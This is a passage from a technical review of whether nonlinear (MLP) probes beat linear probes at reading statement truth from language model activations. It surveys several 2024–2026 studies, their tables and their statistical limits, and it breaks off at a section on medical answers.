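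Readers also proposed a cause that requires no deliberate computation of exclusive-or. A model may write a feature slightly differently depending on what else is in the text, for example because the same attention heads handle both. Suppose it writes a along a vector u in affirmative sentences and along u′ in negated ones. Its contribution to the activation is then

a (u + u′)/2 + a·p (u − u′)/2

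The second term carries the product. Any systematic difference between u and u′ thus creates a direction for a·p, although it may be faint.

Exclusive-or may also be linearly readable because the model computes AND. With features coded as 0 or 1, the exclusive-or of a and b equals a + b − 2(a AND b), so a linear probe can read it if the model also stores "a and b" in its own direction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) shows that one layer can compute the ANDs of all pairs of features with fewer hidden neurons than there are pairs, provided that few features are active at once. *Compressed Computation* (2025) examined a toy network for this task and found that linear probes could read exclusive-or from it. By the published values, this required weights about 2.4 times as large overall as those needed to read a single feature. A squared penalty on the weights would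 be nearly six times as large, so a heavily penalised linear probe may miss a combination that a lightly penalised one can read.

This difference in strength may also explain why linear probes generalise. Marks pointed out that a probe trained only on "Alice" statements can't distinguish truth from the combination of truth and "Alice", because they agree on all its training data. If the model stored both equally strongly, the probe would use both equally and do no better than chance on "Bob" statements. In fact, probes transferred well from "Alice" to "Bob" statements but poorly from affirmative to negated ones. In his plots, "not" appeared in the first principal component and "Alice" in the third, while their exclusive-or became visible only from about the sixth. Most combinations seem too weak to mislead a probe, but the combination of truth and negation is strong.

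These experiments weaken the case for an MLP probe where it looks most convincing, which is when the probe has to learn the product of two features. This is the standard example of something a linear probe can't learn, but the language model may have already computed the product. The experiments also make a high score from a linear probe harder to interpret, since the probe may be reading a combination of features that plays no role in what the model does.

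### Curved boundaries and the length of an activation

A probe can also allow for products directly. *Beyond Liars' Bench*, a 2026 study of lie detection, defines a quadratic probe (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026) with the score

f(h) = wᵀh + hᵀWh + b

where W is a matrix of weights for pairs of entries. One term of the form (u·h)(v·h) is enough for the product example, with u reading a and v reading p. A full matrix would have millions of weights, so the probe restricts W, for instance to a low rank. A quadratic probe of rank one has far fewer parameters than SAPLMA and would be a more economical test for this kind of nonlinearity.

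Vicidomini tried a different nonlinear score on affirmative statements. He suspected that falsehood might appear as a rotation, so he measured the angle of each activation in the plane of the two main directions of difference. The table gives AUCs on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Statements | One direction | Angle in two dimensions | Linear probe in two dimensions | Linear probe on the full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
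| Well-known facts | 0.938 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 0.792 | 0.771 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA | 0.638 | 0.676 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

The angle helped only on the mixed set, where it added 0.038, compared with 0.203 for a linear probe on the full activation. Vicidomini withdrew the idea because an angle also separates the classes when falsehood merely reverses the sign along one direction. The test covered only two dimensions, so it would have missed a curved pattern elsewhere in the activation.

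*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives a limit on how well linear probes can detect demographic information when activations lie on a curved surface. If the surface is a sphere of radius R, two classes can be at most 2R apart in a straight line, however far apart they are along the surface. With noise of standard deviation σ, the AUC of a linear probe can't exceed Φ(√2 R/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This ceiling is 0.92 when σ equals the radius and 0.998 when σ is half the radius. Kernel and MLP probes can exceed it. Hai and Li did not study truth, but if truth were represented on a similar surface, an MLP would have a noticeable advantage only if the noise were large compared with the radius.

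Their theory also covers texts that contain no information about the label, which limit every kind of probe. For truth, the equivalent is statements of facts the model doesn't know. Suppose a model knows a fraction α of the facts and a perfect probe gives all the unknown ones the same middling score. The probe then ranks a true statement above a false one unless both are unknown, when its ranking is right half the time. Its AUC is 1 − (1 − α)²/2, or 0.875 for a model that knows half of the facts.

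The clearest theoretical case for a nonlinear probe comes from the toy model of Ravfogel and colleagues, which learned to separate true from false linearly. Before it does so, truth affects only the length of a vector. When the model reads "The capital of France is Rome", it adds up roughly these components:

−France + Italy + Paris − Rome

For the false statement "The capital of France is Rome", the model computes −France + Italy + Paris − Rome, where Paris is the correct answer and Italy is the country Rome belongs to. If the coefficients all have size 1, the squared length of this sum is 4. For "The capital of France is Paris", the sum is −France + France + Paris − Paris, which is zero. False statements therefore have longer vectors than true ones, but the two classes have the same average. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that no linear separator exists at this stage. An MLP could separate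 the classes by measuring the length.

The model's normalisation step then removes the MLP's advantage. It divides each vector by its length, which makes any component common to all texts larger in true statements than in false ones. If that component has size 1 and the other parts are as above, it stays at 1 for the true statement and shrinks to 1/√5, or about 0.45, for the false one. A linear probe can use this difference to separate true statements from false ones. In a trained one-layer model, linear classifiers did no better before normalisation than always choosing the more common class, but they separated the classes after it.

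Truth probes usually read the residual stream before normalisation, so this mechanism could in principle prevent a linear probe from detecting truth. But in a model with many layers, each layer receives normalised input and can write a linear truth signal back into the residual stream. On CounterFact statements about the languages people speak, a linear classifier was more than 95% accurate in all the middle and late layers of LLaMA3-8B, so a nonlinear probe could gain less than five points there. If the toy mechanism operates in large models, a bigger gain would most likely appear at the layer where the model first compares a claim with what it has memorised, though normalising the activations before training the linear probe might remove that gain.

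A nonlinear probe may also have an advantage during training, after a model has memorised facts but before a linear probe can tell true statements from false ones. In one version of the experiment, this gap lasted from about the 1,000th batch of training data to about the 7,500th. Small transformers trained on CounterFact sentences also memorised facts first and encoded truth linearly later. Ravfogel and colleagues used only linear classifiers, so it remains open whether an MLP would detect truth earlier.

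## Side-by-side results on factual statements

Experiments are needed to measure how much a nonlinear probe gains over a linear one. In October 2025, Haller and colleagues trained SAPLMA's network and a single-layer version of it on the same activations, using ten models and four datasets. They mainly wanted to know whether a model still separates true from false statements when the wording changes, and they used several classifiers to check that the answer didn't depend on the choice of classifier. They therefore published few paired scores that show the gain directly.

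### The set-up and the original statements

Of the ten models, four were from the Llama 3 series (1 to 70 billion parameters), two from Gemma 3 and four from the OLMo family. The datasets were the True-False statements and three collections of multiple-choice questions: TruthfulQA, OpenBookQA (whose questions often need some reasoning) and MMLU (which covers school, university and professional subjects). Haller and colleagues joined each multiple-choice question to one of its candidate answers, and the probe had to tell whether the answer was correct.

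Haller and colleagues trained both probes for five passes through the data, with the same optimiser, a step size of 0.01 and no penalty on large weights. They divided the statements into six parts and tested the probes on each part after training them on the other five. Unlike Azaria and Mitchell, they mixed the topics before dividing the statements, so each test part contained topics that were also in the training data. They tried six layers in nine of the models and four in the smallest. For each probe, they used the layer where it scored best on the original wording.

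This design keeps nearly everything constant except the hidden layers. Its main weakness is that the linear probe has no weight penalty. In Lee and colleagues' tests on question-answering and dialogue data, a stronger penalty alone raised the AUC of logistic regression by 0.022 on average, so if the multilayer perceptron beats the linear probe by about that much in a comparison like this one, the difference could come from poor regularisation of the linear probe.

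On the original True-False statements, both probes had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. So did P(True), a method that shows the model six examples and then measures the probability it gives to the label "correct" for the statement. For the other models, the two probes' AUCs appear together only as points in plots. The appendix lists AUCs of 0.59, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98 for the four Llama models in order of size, but doesn't name the method that produced them. It also gives the MLP's AUC for every MMLU topic, from 0.52 in college mathematics to 0.91 in marketing. A nonlinear probe has much more room to improve on a linear one on these topics than on the True-False statements, but the linear probe's AUCs for them are missing.

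### Typos, reordering and translation

Haller and colleagues then altered the statements by adding one to five typos, inserting stray punctuation at intervals of 25 down to 5 characters, rearranging clauses to resemble Yoda's speech in *Star Wars*, machine-translating them into French and Spanish, or negating them. They trained and tested new probes on each altered version, so a low score means that the activations for the altered statements are hard to classify, not just that a probe trained on the original statements failed to transfer.

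A straight line fitted to AUC against average perplexity summarises the results. A more negative slope means that AUC falls faster as the text becomes less likely. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the True-False statements, the main text gives slopes of −0.46 for the MLP and −0.43 for the linear probe, but the appendix tables swap the two values. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the difference of 0.03 is well below the standard errors of 0.07 and 0.08.

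The next table gives the slopes from the appendix, with the linear probe first and the MLP second in each cell.

| Model | True-False | TruthfulQA | OpenBookQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.00 / −0.07 | 0.00 / −0.10 | 0.00 / −0.05 | 0.00 / 0.29 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 / −0.17 | 0.00 / −0.44 | 0.00 / −0.17 | 0.00 / 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.47 / −0.71 | −0.78 / −0.78 | −0.40 / −0.44 | −0.46 / −0.47 |
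| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.49 / −0.45 | −0.64 / −0.75 | −0.77 / −0.73 | −1.13 / −1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 / −0.43 | −0.42 / −0.46 | −0.87 / −0.77 | −1.89 / −1.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 / −1.53 | −2.14 / −2.22 | −1.42 / −1.77 | −3.35 / −5.30 |
| OLMo 7B Base | −0.79 / −1.45 | −0.36 / −0.45 | −0.49 / −0.47 | −0.23 / −0.40 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −0.84 / −1.37 | −0.30 / −0.38 | −0.49 / −0.50 | −0.66 / −0.49 |
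| OLMo 2 7B | −0.69 / −0.68 | −0.47 / −0.54 | −0.68 / −0.66 | −1.39 / −1.66 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −0.69 / −0.62 | −0.52 / −0.63 | −0.56 / −0.50 | −1.20 / −1.20 |

Excluding Gemma, the two probes have similar slopes on all three question sets, with no difference much larger than its standard error. On True-False, however, the MLP's slope is steeper by two to three standard errors for both OLMo 7B models and Llama 3.2 1B, assuming the two slopes are independent.

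A steeper slope has two possible explanations. The MLP may do worse than the linear probe on distorted text, perhaps because it overfits the noise. Or it may have started from a higher AUC and fallen to the linear probe's level, which would mean there was a positive nonlinear gain on the original statements. The slopes alone can't distinguish these explanations, and they can't be converted into AUC points. Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor is a correlation and can't go below −1, and their table includes slopes as low as −5.30.

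The Gemma results provide little evidence about the effect of nonlinearity. In seven of the eight cells, the linear probe has a slope of 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00, so its AUC hardly moved under any of the changes. If the probe had learned something, its AUC would vary at least a little. Most likely, training failed and the probe gave every statement the same score, which always results in an AUC of 0.5. Large activations and a large step size could cause this by pushing the sigmoid to exactly 0 or 1. In that case, an MLP that did better on Gemma would only have outperformed a linear probe that failed to train.

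Each kind of alteration also affected the two probes similarly. With typos, punctuation changes and reordering, AUC fell roughly in line with the rise in perplexity. Translation lowered AUC more, even though it barely changed perplexity. If translation had only made the boundary between true and false statements more curved, an MLP retrained on the translations should have kept its AUC while the linear probe lost some. The similar drop in both probes suggests that the MLP's hidden layers don't recover what translation removes, although machine translation may also have changed the meaning of some statements and made their labels wrong.

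### Negation after retraining

Negating the True-False statements did not change either probe's AUC for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while P(True) did noticeably worse. Retraining removes the problem that Levinstein and Herrmann found with SAPLMA on negated statements, so Haller and colleagues attribute that earlier failure to the trained probe rather than to the model's representations.

The result shows that a linear probe can sort negated statements into true and false using the model's activations, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents the truth of those statements. Nearly all the statements in the altered set are negated, and a negated statement is true exactly when the things it names don't belong together. A probe can therefore score well by detecting whether two things, such as Zagreb and Japan, belong together and reversing the answer, even if the model never combines that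 association with the word "not".

For the same reason, this test can't reveal a product of association and polarity that only an MLP could compute. When polarity is constant, the product is the association with its sign reversed. An MLP would have an advantage only on a set that mixes affirmative and negated statements.

Bao and colleagues disagree with Haller and colleagues about the cause. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. Counting any AUC above 0.5 as success, they found that the probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, so they attribute the failure to weaker language models. Both accounts could be right if a weaker model stores the association between the things a statement names more strongly than it stores the statement's truth, since a probe trained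 on affirmative statements will then learn mainly the association. Neither group attributes the failure to the MLP probe's hidden layers. From Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, Bao and colleagues found negligible differences between the MLP and the three linear probes they tried, though they give the scores only in a chart.

### How much room the tests leave

If a linear probe has an AUC of 0.96, an MLP can improve it by at most 0.04. If the scores for each class follow a Gaussian distribution with equal spread, an AUC of 0.96 corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. An MLP could in principle correctly classify the other 11% of statements, which would matter for a monitor. Under the same assumptions, an accuracy of 95% corresponds to an AUC of about 0.99, which an MLP could improve by only 0.01.

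Some of this room for improvement may be out of reach for any probe. By the earlier formula for unknown facts, a perfect probe would reach an AUC of only 0.96 if the model did not know 28% of the facts. Wrong labels have a more direct effect, because mislabelling 1% of the statements in each class lowers a perfect classifier's AUC by 0.01. On MMLU, Haller and colleagues found that AUC was consistently higher for questions the model had answered correctly, which suggests that missing knowledge accounts for some of the errors there.

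Sampling error also limits what a comparison can detect. If a probe is right with probability q, its measured accuracy on n independent statements has a standard error of

√(q(1 − q)/n)

For q = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the standard error is √(0.0475/1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points. One test part in Haller and colleagues' True-False experiment has about 1,000 statements. If each probe had its own test set of this size, the standard error of the difference would be about 1 point, and a true gain of nearly 2 points could easily be mistaken for noise.

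Testing both probes on the same statements makes the comparison more precise, because the statements that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If exactly one probe is right on a share d of the n statements, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about √(d/n). For example, if each probe makes 50 errors on 1,000 statements and 40 of the errors are shared, exactly one probe is right on 20 statements, so d is 2%. The table shows the smallest observed gain that would be significant at the usual 5% level for this value of d.

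| Test statements | Standard error of 95% accuracy | Smallest significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| 299 (a fifth of the city set) | 1.3 points | 1.6 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 6,084 (the whole True-False set) | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |

On 1,000 statements, a gain of 0.8 points would not count as significant, although it would remove about a sixth of the linear probe's errors. These figures are somewhat optimistic for the True-False data, because several statements may come from the same row of a table and so are not fully independent, and because probes trained on different samples would vary. If a single experiment of this size finds no detectable difference, the gain is probably below about two points but could still be above zero.

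### Other comparisons on short statements

Several of the best-known studies of these statements did not compare linear probes with MLPs. Marks and Tegmark compared only linear probes, and Servedio and colleagues trained only SAPLMA, which is an MLP. Liu and colleagues included the True-False statements among their more than 40 datasets, but they chose logistic regression and the mass-mean probe for ease of interpretation and did not train an MLP.

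Liu and colleagues tried a more flexible method than an MLP probe by fine-tuning all of LLaMA-2-7B-chat to judge correctness. On new tasks, the fine-tuned model was 77.7% accurate, while logistic regression on the original model's activations averaged 69.2%. When they applied the same probe, without retraining it, to the fine-tuned model's activations, the probe's accuracy rose to 75.2%. Most of the improvement therefore appears to come from changes to the activations that make correctness easier to read linearly. An MLP on the original activations can't make such changes, so its gain over logistic regression might be much smaller, but this experiment doesn't show how large it would be.

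Bao and colleagues give numbers for one direct comparison on short statements, which tested statements about animals using layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. The MLP and all three linear probes reached an AUC of 1.0. With random model weights, the MLP scored 0.52 and logistic regression 0.50. This 0.02 gap suggests roughly how large a difference can arise without any nonlinear truth signal.

*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared the probes on three instruction-tuned models, compressed to 4 bits per weight to fit on a small graphics card. The MLP had hidden layers of 256 and 64 units. Two of the four datasets consist of short factual claims. One is FEVER, a collection of claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. The other is a synthetic set about capital cities, chemical symbols, authors and planets, with items such as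 "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Berlin".

The table lists the paired AUCs on short factual statements. Where the two probes did best at different layers, it gives the linear probe's layer first.

| Study | Model | Layer | Statements | Linear | MLP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haller and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Best of six | True-False | ≥ 0.96 | ≥ 0.96 | −0.04 to +0.04 |
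| Bao and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | Animals | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17 | FEVER | 0.955 | 0.953 | −0.002 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 14 / 15 | FEVER | 0.960 | 0.959 | −0.001 |
| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 20 / 21 | FEVER | 0.921 | 0.927 | +0.006 |
| Aiersilan | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32 / 28 | Synthetic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Aiersilan | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18 / 20 | Synthetic | 0.998 | 0.999 | +0.001 |
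| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17 / 18 | Synthetic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No exact difference is larger than 0.006. The table leaves out *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) because it shows its scores only in a plot, where the MLP scores below logistic regression. The table also omits specialised material, such as the medical statements in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*.

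The FEVER rows are the most informative because the linear probe's scores there left room for improvement. But each test set has only 80 of a dataset's 400 items, so AUCs between 0.92 and 0.96 have a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03 on a single split, several times the largest difference in the table. Aiersilan trained each probe from three random seeds and averaged the scores, which reduces some of the noise. But picking each probe's best layer by its test score inflates both results and favours the probe whose scores vary more from layer to layer.

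A larger experiment suggests that much of Aiersilan's biggest gain was noise. On TruthfulQA, Aiersilan's MLP beat the linear probe by 0.010 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the largest difference in any of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. Lee and colleagues tested the base version of the same model on 4,135 TruthfulQA items, about ten times as many as Aiersilan. Their MLP had an AUC of 0.944, against 0.943 for a strongly penalised logistic regression. This is not an exact replication, because the model versions and training methods differ, but it does not support a gain of 0.010.

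The synthetic rows are weaker evidence than their near-perfect scores suggest. The set has 400 items but draws on 78 facts, with one true and one false item for each, which makes only 156 different items. It therefore probably contains many repeats or close variants, some of them in both the training and the test data. A probe could then score well by memorising training statements.

Accuracy on the same synthetic statements gives a different impression from AUC:

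| Model | Linear accuracy | MLP accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 93.3% | 98.8% | 5.5 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 91.3% | 97.5% | 6.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 96.3% | 99.2% | 2.9 points |

These accuracies are weaker evidence for a nonlinear truth signal on short statements than they would be alone, because the linear probe's AUC is at least 0.998 for all three models. Nearly all its errors therefore come from the fixed threshold of 0.5, which is in the wrong place for its scores. This may be because training was short. With 280 training items in batches of 128, 30 passes amount to about 90 steps, and at a step size of 0.001 the optimiser can move the probe's constant by only about 0.1. An MLP can shift its output further in the same number of steps because many weights change together. Choosing a better threshold for the linear probe on the validation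 items would probably remove most of the MLP's gain.

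## Differences between layers and between models

Most comparisons of linear and MLP probes, including that of Haller and colleagues, use the layer where each probe does best, which leaves an MLP little room to improve on a linear probe. It has more room at layers where a linear probe does badly, and perhaps more in some language models than in others.

In models such as Llama, the full stop has the same embedding in every sentence, so a probe that reads it before the first layer can do no better than chance. The first layers add information from earlier tokens. An early layer might contain the names Zagreb and Japan but not whether Zagreb is in Japan. An MLP probe would then have to learn which cities are in which countries from its training statements, and would have no information about cities missing from them. A slightly later layer might contain whether the city is in the country and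 whether the statement includes "not", but not yet the product of the two, which an MLP can compute and a linear probe cannot.

An MLP is therefore probably most useful in a narrow band of layers, after the model has retrieved a fact but before it has computed whether the sentence is true. A study that tests only a few layers could miss these layers. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* fitted an MLP at every layer and found only a small average gain.

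### Four probes in four models

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, published in January 2026, Shivam Adarsh, Maria Maistro and Christina Lioma trained four kinds of probe across the layers of four instruction-tuned models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B). They used an MLP and three linear probes, which were logistic regression, a mass-mean probe and a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with the flat surface that leaves the widest gap between them. The claims came from fact-checks on geography, politics and science, from film plots, from a legal task about whether a bill matters to a company, and from ConflictQA, a dataset for studying how models respond when a text contradicts what they have learned.

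Adarsh and colleagues told the model whether to answer "Yes" or "No" to each claim and saved the activation at the end of the prompt. They labelled each example by whether the instructed answer was correct, not by whether the claim was true.

| Claim | Instructed answer | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | True |
| True | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | True |

The labels again follow an exclusive-or pattern. A probe that detects only whether the claim is true will score 50%, because each claim appears once with each label. If a layer stores the claim's truth and the instructed answer separately, an MLP can combine them correctly but a linear probe can't. An MLP therefore has a better chance of outperforming a linear probe with this design than with plain affirmative statements.

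Adarsh and colleagues found that logistic regression and the support vector machine were the most accurate, the mass-mean probe did reasonably well, and the MLP was weaker. They write in the appendix that accuracy peaked in the middle layers for every model and dataset, but in the main text they write only that it often did, and that it was usually low in the early layers. They mention no layer where the MLP was more accurate than the linear probes, and they give the accuracies only as curves, without a table or error bars for the difference between them.

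The MLP's lower accuracy again points to overfitting or poor training, and overfitting is likely because the datasets are small. Each legal set has 500 claims, which gives about 800 training examples if the probe is trained on both answers to 80% of them. Adarsh and colleagues also dropped every claim for which the model disobeyed any of its instructions. With a supporting passage in the prompt, Llama obeyed on only 50% of the political claims and 41% of one ConflictQA set. Adarsh and colleagues do not describe the MLP's size or how they trained it, so a smaller or better-regularised network might have matched the linear probes.

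The high linear accuracies also may not show that the probes detect truth. If 80% of the claims in a set are false, "no" is the correct answer 80% of the time, and a probe that detects only the instructed answer is 80% accurate without any information about truth. A set with equal numbers of true and false claims would rule this out.

For each claim, Adarsh and colleagues subtracted the activation for the false answer from the activation for the correct one, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Their main measurement was the angle between these two differences. In Llama and Mistral, the differences were nearly perpendicular until about layer 9 and most similar near layer 15. In the smaller models, Qwen and SmolLM, the change came later, and the differences were most similar at layers 20 to 25. The angle doesn't depend on which answer is correct, because reversing a claim's label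 reverses both differences. The later change in the smaller models could just as well show where they settle on a representation of "Yes" and "No" as where they form a stable truth direction.

### Why linear accuracy can fall in late layers

Accuracy often falls again after the middle layers, as SAPLMA's did in Llama 2-7b. One explanation is that the late layers prepare the next word and their activations no longer contain much information about truth. Another is that the information is still there, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

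Training an MLP at every layer helps to show whether the information has gone or has become nonlinear. The MLP's accuracy should fall along with the linear probe's if the information has gone, but stay high if it has become nonlinear. The figures below are invented to show the two patterns.

| Probe | Middle layer | Last layer, information gone | Last layer, information nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
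| Linear | 95% | 75% | 75% |
| MLP | 95% | 75% | 94% |
| Nonlinear gain | 0 points | 0 points | 19 points |

A gain of 19 points could still come from the MLP memorising its training data. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words and their grammatical forms, offers a way to check. It trains a linear classifier and an MLP with 64 hidden units at each layer, then trains both again on a control task in which every word has an arbitrary label. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. The gap at a layer is

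gap = (MLP accuracy − MLP control accuracy) − (linear accuracy − linear control accuracy)

Suppose that in the last column of the table the control accuracy is 70% for the MLP and 55% for the linear probe. Subtracting control accuracy from each probe's accuracy reduces the gap between the probes from 19 points to (94 − 70) − (75 − 55) = 4 points.

If the control gave each statement its own random label, no probe could predict the labels of new statements. Both control accuracies would then be about 50%, and subtracting them would not change the gap between the probes. The control could instead give each city a random label and use it for every sentence about that city. High control accuracy would then show that the MLP can memorise cities, but not that it did so when trained to predict truth. In Marks and Tegmark's city set, each city appears in one true and one false statement, so the city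 alone doesn't predict whether a statement is true. Subtracting the control accuracy could therefore hide a real nonlinear gain, and it would be better to report the accuracies separately.

Existing results give some support to the view that the information becomes harder to extract by any means. SAPLMA is an MLP, and its accuracy falls in late layers. Adarsh and colleagues report that their MLP, like their linear probes, is most accurate in middle layers. If the encoding of truth merely became nonlinear in late layers, these MLPs should have lost less accuracy. This evidence is indirect, however. Azaria and Mitchell tested SAPLMA on topics absent from its training data, so its accuracy could fall because late layers represent truth differently for each topic, even if a probe trained on the tested topic could still detect truth there.

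Probe accuracy does not always fall in the later layers. *DePass* (2025) trained a logistic regression probe at every layer of several Llama and Qwen models, using statements from CounterFact and TruthfulQA. Accuracy rose with depth and often exceeded 90% in the middle-to-late layers. *DePass* tested each probe on statements from the dataset it was trained on, which may be why the probes kept their accuracy in layers where SAPLMA lost some. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found the strongest linear signals mostly in the third quarter of a model's layers, but some of their probes did best at the last layer.

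A linear probe's accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to either explanation. Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so a penalty and step size that suit a middle layer may not suit a late one. The signal may also be stronger at another token. On city statements, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's probes selected the second-to-last token slightly more often than the last. A fair test would tune both probes separately at each layer and try more than one token.

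### The claim that some models need nonlinear probes

How well an MLP probe does compared with a linear one might also depend on the language model. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), for example, the MLP fell furthest behind the linear probe in Mistral. In the November 2025 version of their study, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad wrote that linear probing was not sufficient for some models trained with human feedback or by distillation (training a model to imitate another's outputs). They gave Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B as examples.

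They studied 16 models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, seven of them base models and nine chat models. Their statements concern the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Some of the statements are neither true nor false because they name invented things, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They call their probe sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. To learn what marks a true statement, it works as follows:

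1. It treats each statement as a bag of token activations and trains a linear support vector machine on the bags. It assumes that at least one token in each true statement carries the signal, without knowing which.
2. It scores every token in the true statements. It keeps the highest-scoring ones as positive examples, provided they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia".
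3. It trains an ordinary linear support vector machine on the tokens with their new labels.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train two more probes in the same way, one for false statements and one for statements that are neither true nor false, and combine the three scores into probabilities. A calibration step lets the combined probe abstain when its prediction is uncertain. Each probe scores a token by a weighted sum. They did not train a nonlinear probe, and in the 2025 version they leave nonlinear kernels to future work.

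Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's evidence for nonlinearity came from interventions. If a model uses a truth direction, pushing an activation one way along it should make correct answers more likely, and pushing the other way should make them less likely. The interventions had this effect in many models but not in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The researchers concluded that one needs to capture the nonlinearity between a model's internal representations and its output.

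That claim concerns how the model uses the information, whereas a nonlinear probe would help only if the activations encoded the information nonlinearly. Linear probes still classified statements well in both models. In the 2026 version, the average Matthews correlation on city statements was 0.963 (1 is perfect and 0 is guessing), with a standard error of 0.003. If that is the standard error across the 16 models, the worst model must have scored at least 0.91, or about 94% of statements classified correctly. An MLP therefore has little room to improve on this dataset in any of the models.

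The results for chat models also count against the idea that human feedback makes models represent truth nonlinearly. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, the average correlation was 0.77 for chat models and 0.68 for base models. The exception was Gemma-7B, whose chat version scored much lower. In addition, an intervention failed in only two models, which is too few to separate the effect of a training method from other differences between models.

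### What a failed intervention shows

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, t and u, which are both +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the model's output depends only on u. A linear probe that reads t is always right, but pushing the activation along t doesn't change the output, so an intervention can fail even when truth is encoded linearly. Something similar happens with negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus, where probes can read a truth signal that the models' answers reflect poorly.

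If a model stores only the association a and the polarity p, and computes their product later, no linear probe can read truth from a set that mixes affirmative and negated statements. But shifting the activations of an affirmative statement along the direction for a will still change the model's answer. So neither the success nor the failure of an intervention on affirmative statements proves whether truth is encoded linearly.

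An intervention may also fail because the push is too weak, because the probe's direction differs from the one the model uses, or because later layers recover the original information from other tokens. The result depends on how confident the model already is. If it gives the correct word a probability of 0.99, a push can raise the log probability by at most about 0.01, compared with about 0.69 at a probability of 0.5. A very confident model may therefore hardly respond to a push towards truth, however it encodes truth.

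Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's later experiments show how much the method matters. For the version accepted at EMNLP 2026, a conference on natural language processing, they gave each model the start of a true statement, such as "The city of Riga is in", and pushed the activation at its last token both ways along a truth direction. They measured the difference in the correct ending's log probability between the two pushes, and subtracted the same difference for a random ending of the same length. For example, if the pushes changed the log probability of "Latvia" by +0.5 and −0.5, and that of the random ending by +0.1 and −0.1, the effect would be 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

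They repeated this with directions from four linear probes, scaling the push to one or three standard deviations of each probe's scores. The table shows how many of the 48 combinations of model and dataset had a statistically significant effect. TTPD is Bürger and colleagues' probe, which accounts for negation.

| Source of the direction | Weaker push | Stronger push |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 7 | 24 |
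| Support vector machine | 28 | 34 |
| TTPD | 32 | 40 |
| sAwMIL | 33 | 41 |

Every row uses the same models and datasets, and all the directions are linear. If a failed intervention meant that truth was encoded nonlinearly, 41 of the 48 combinations would count as nonlinear under the weaker push along the difference of means, but only 7 under the stronger push along the sAwMIL direction. A failure is therefore at least as much evidence about the chosen direction and strength as about the model.

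Even the successes need some caution, because the test counts any significant effect, including one that makes the correct ending less likely when it should make it more likely. The test also applies the push before the sentence is complete, at a token that sAwMIL's training treats as carrying no truth signal yet. A model could represent the truth of finished statements linearly, along a direction it doesn't use to choose the next word.

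In Adarsh and colleagues' results, the effect of steering also depends on the prompt. Steering along the mass-mean direction switched nearly all the answers of Llama, Mistral and SmolLM, but fewer of Qwen3-4B's. Qwen's success rate varied from 100% on one ConflictQA set to 11% on another. Both sets use the same collection of claims, but in the first the passage in the prompt agrees with what a model has learned, while in the second it contradicts it. The most effective strength for Qwen was 50 in 14 of 16 cases, and 50 is the highest value in the results for any model, so a stronger push might have switched more answers.

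Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad no longer mention nonlinear probes in the abstract of the 2026 version. They still write that truth does not have a linear relationship with the output in all models, but leave the nature of that relationship to future work. Training an MLP and a linear probe on the same tokens and layers of Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-14B would test the original claim. The medical statements would be more informative than the city statements, because the linear probe's average correlation on the medical statements is only 0.79.

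## Medical, mixed-language and numerical material

On the simplest factual statements, a linear probe's AUC is so close to 1 that an MLP can barely improve on it. Medical exam answers leave much more room for improvement. Nishant Mishra, Ameen Abu-Hanna and Iacer Calixto compared the two probes on such answers in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*. The linear probe's average AUC was about 0.71, and the MLP's was 0.037 higher.

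### Medical answers in four styles

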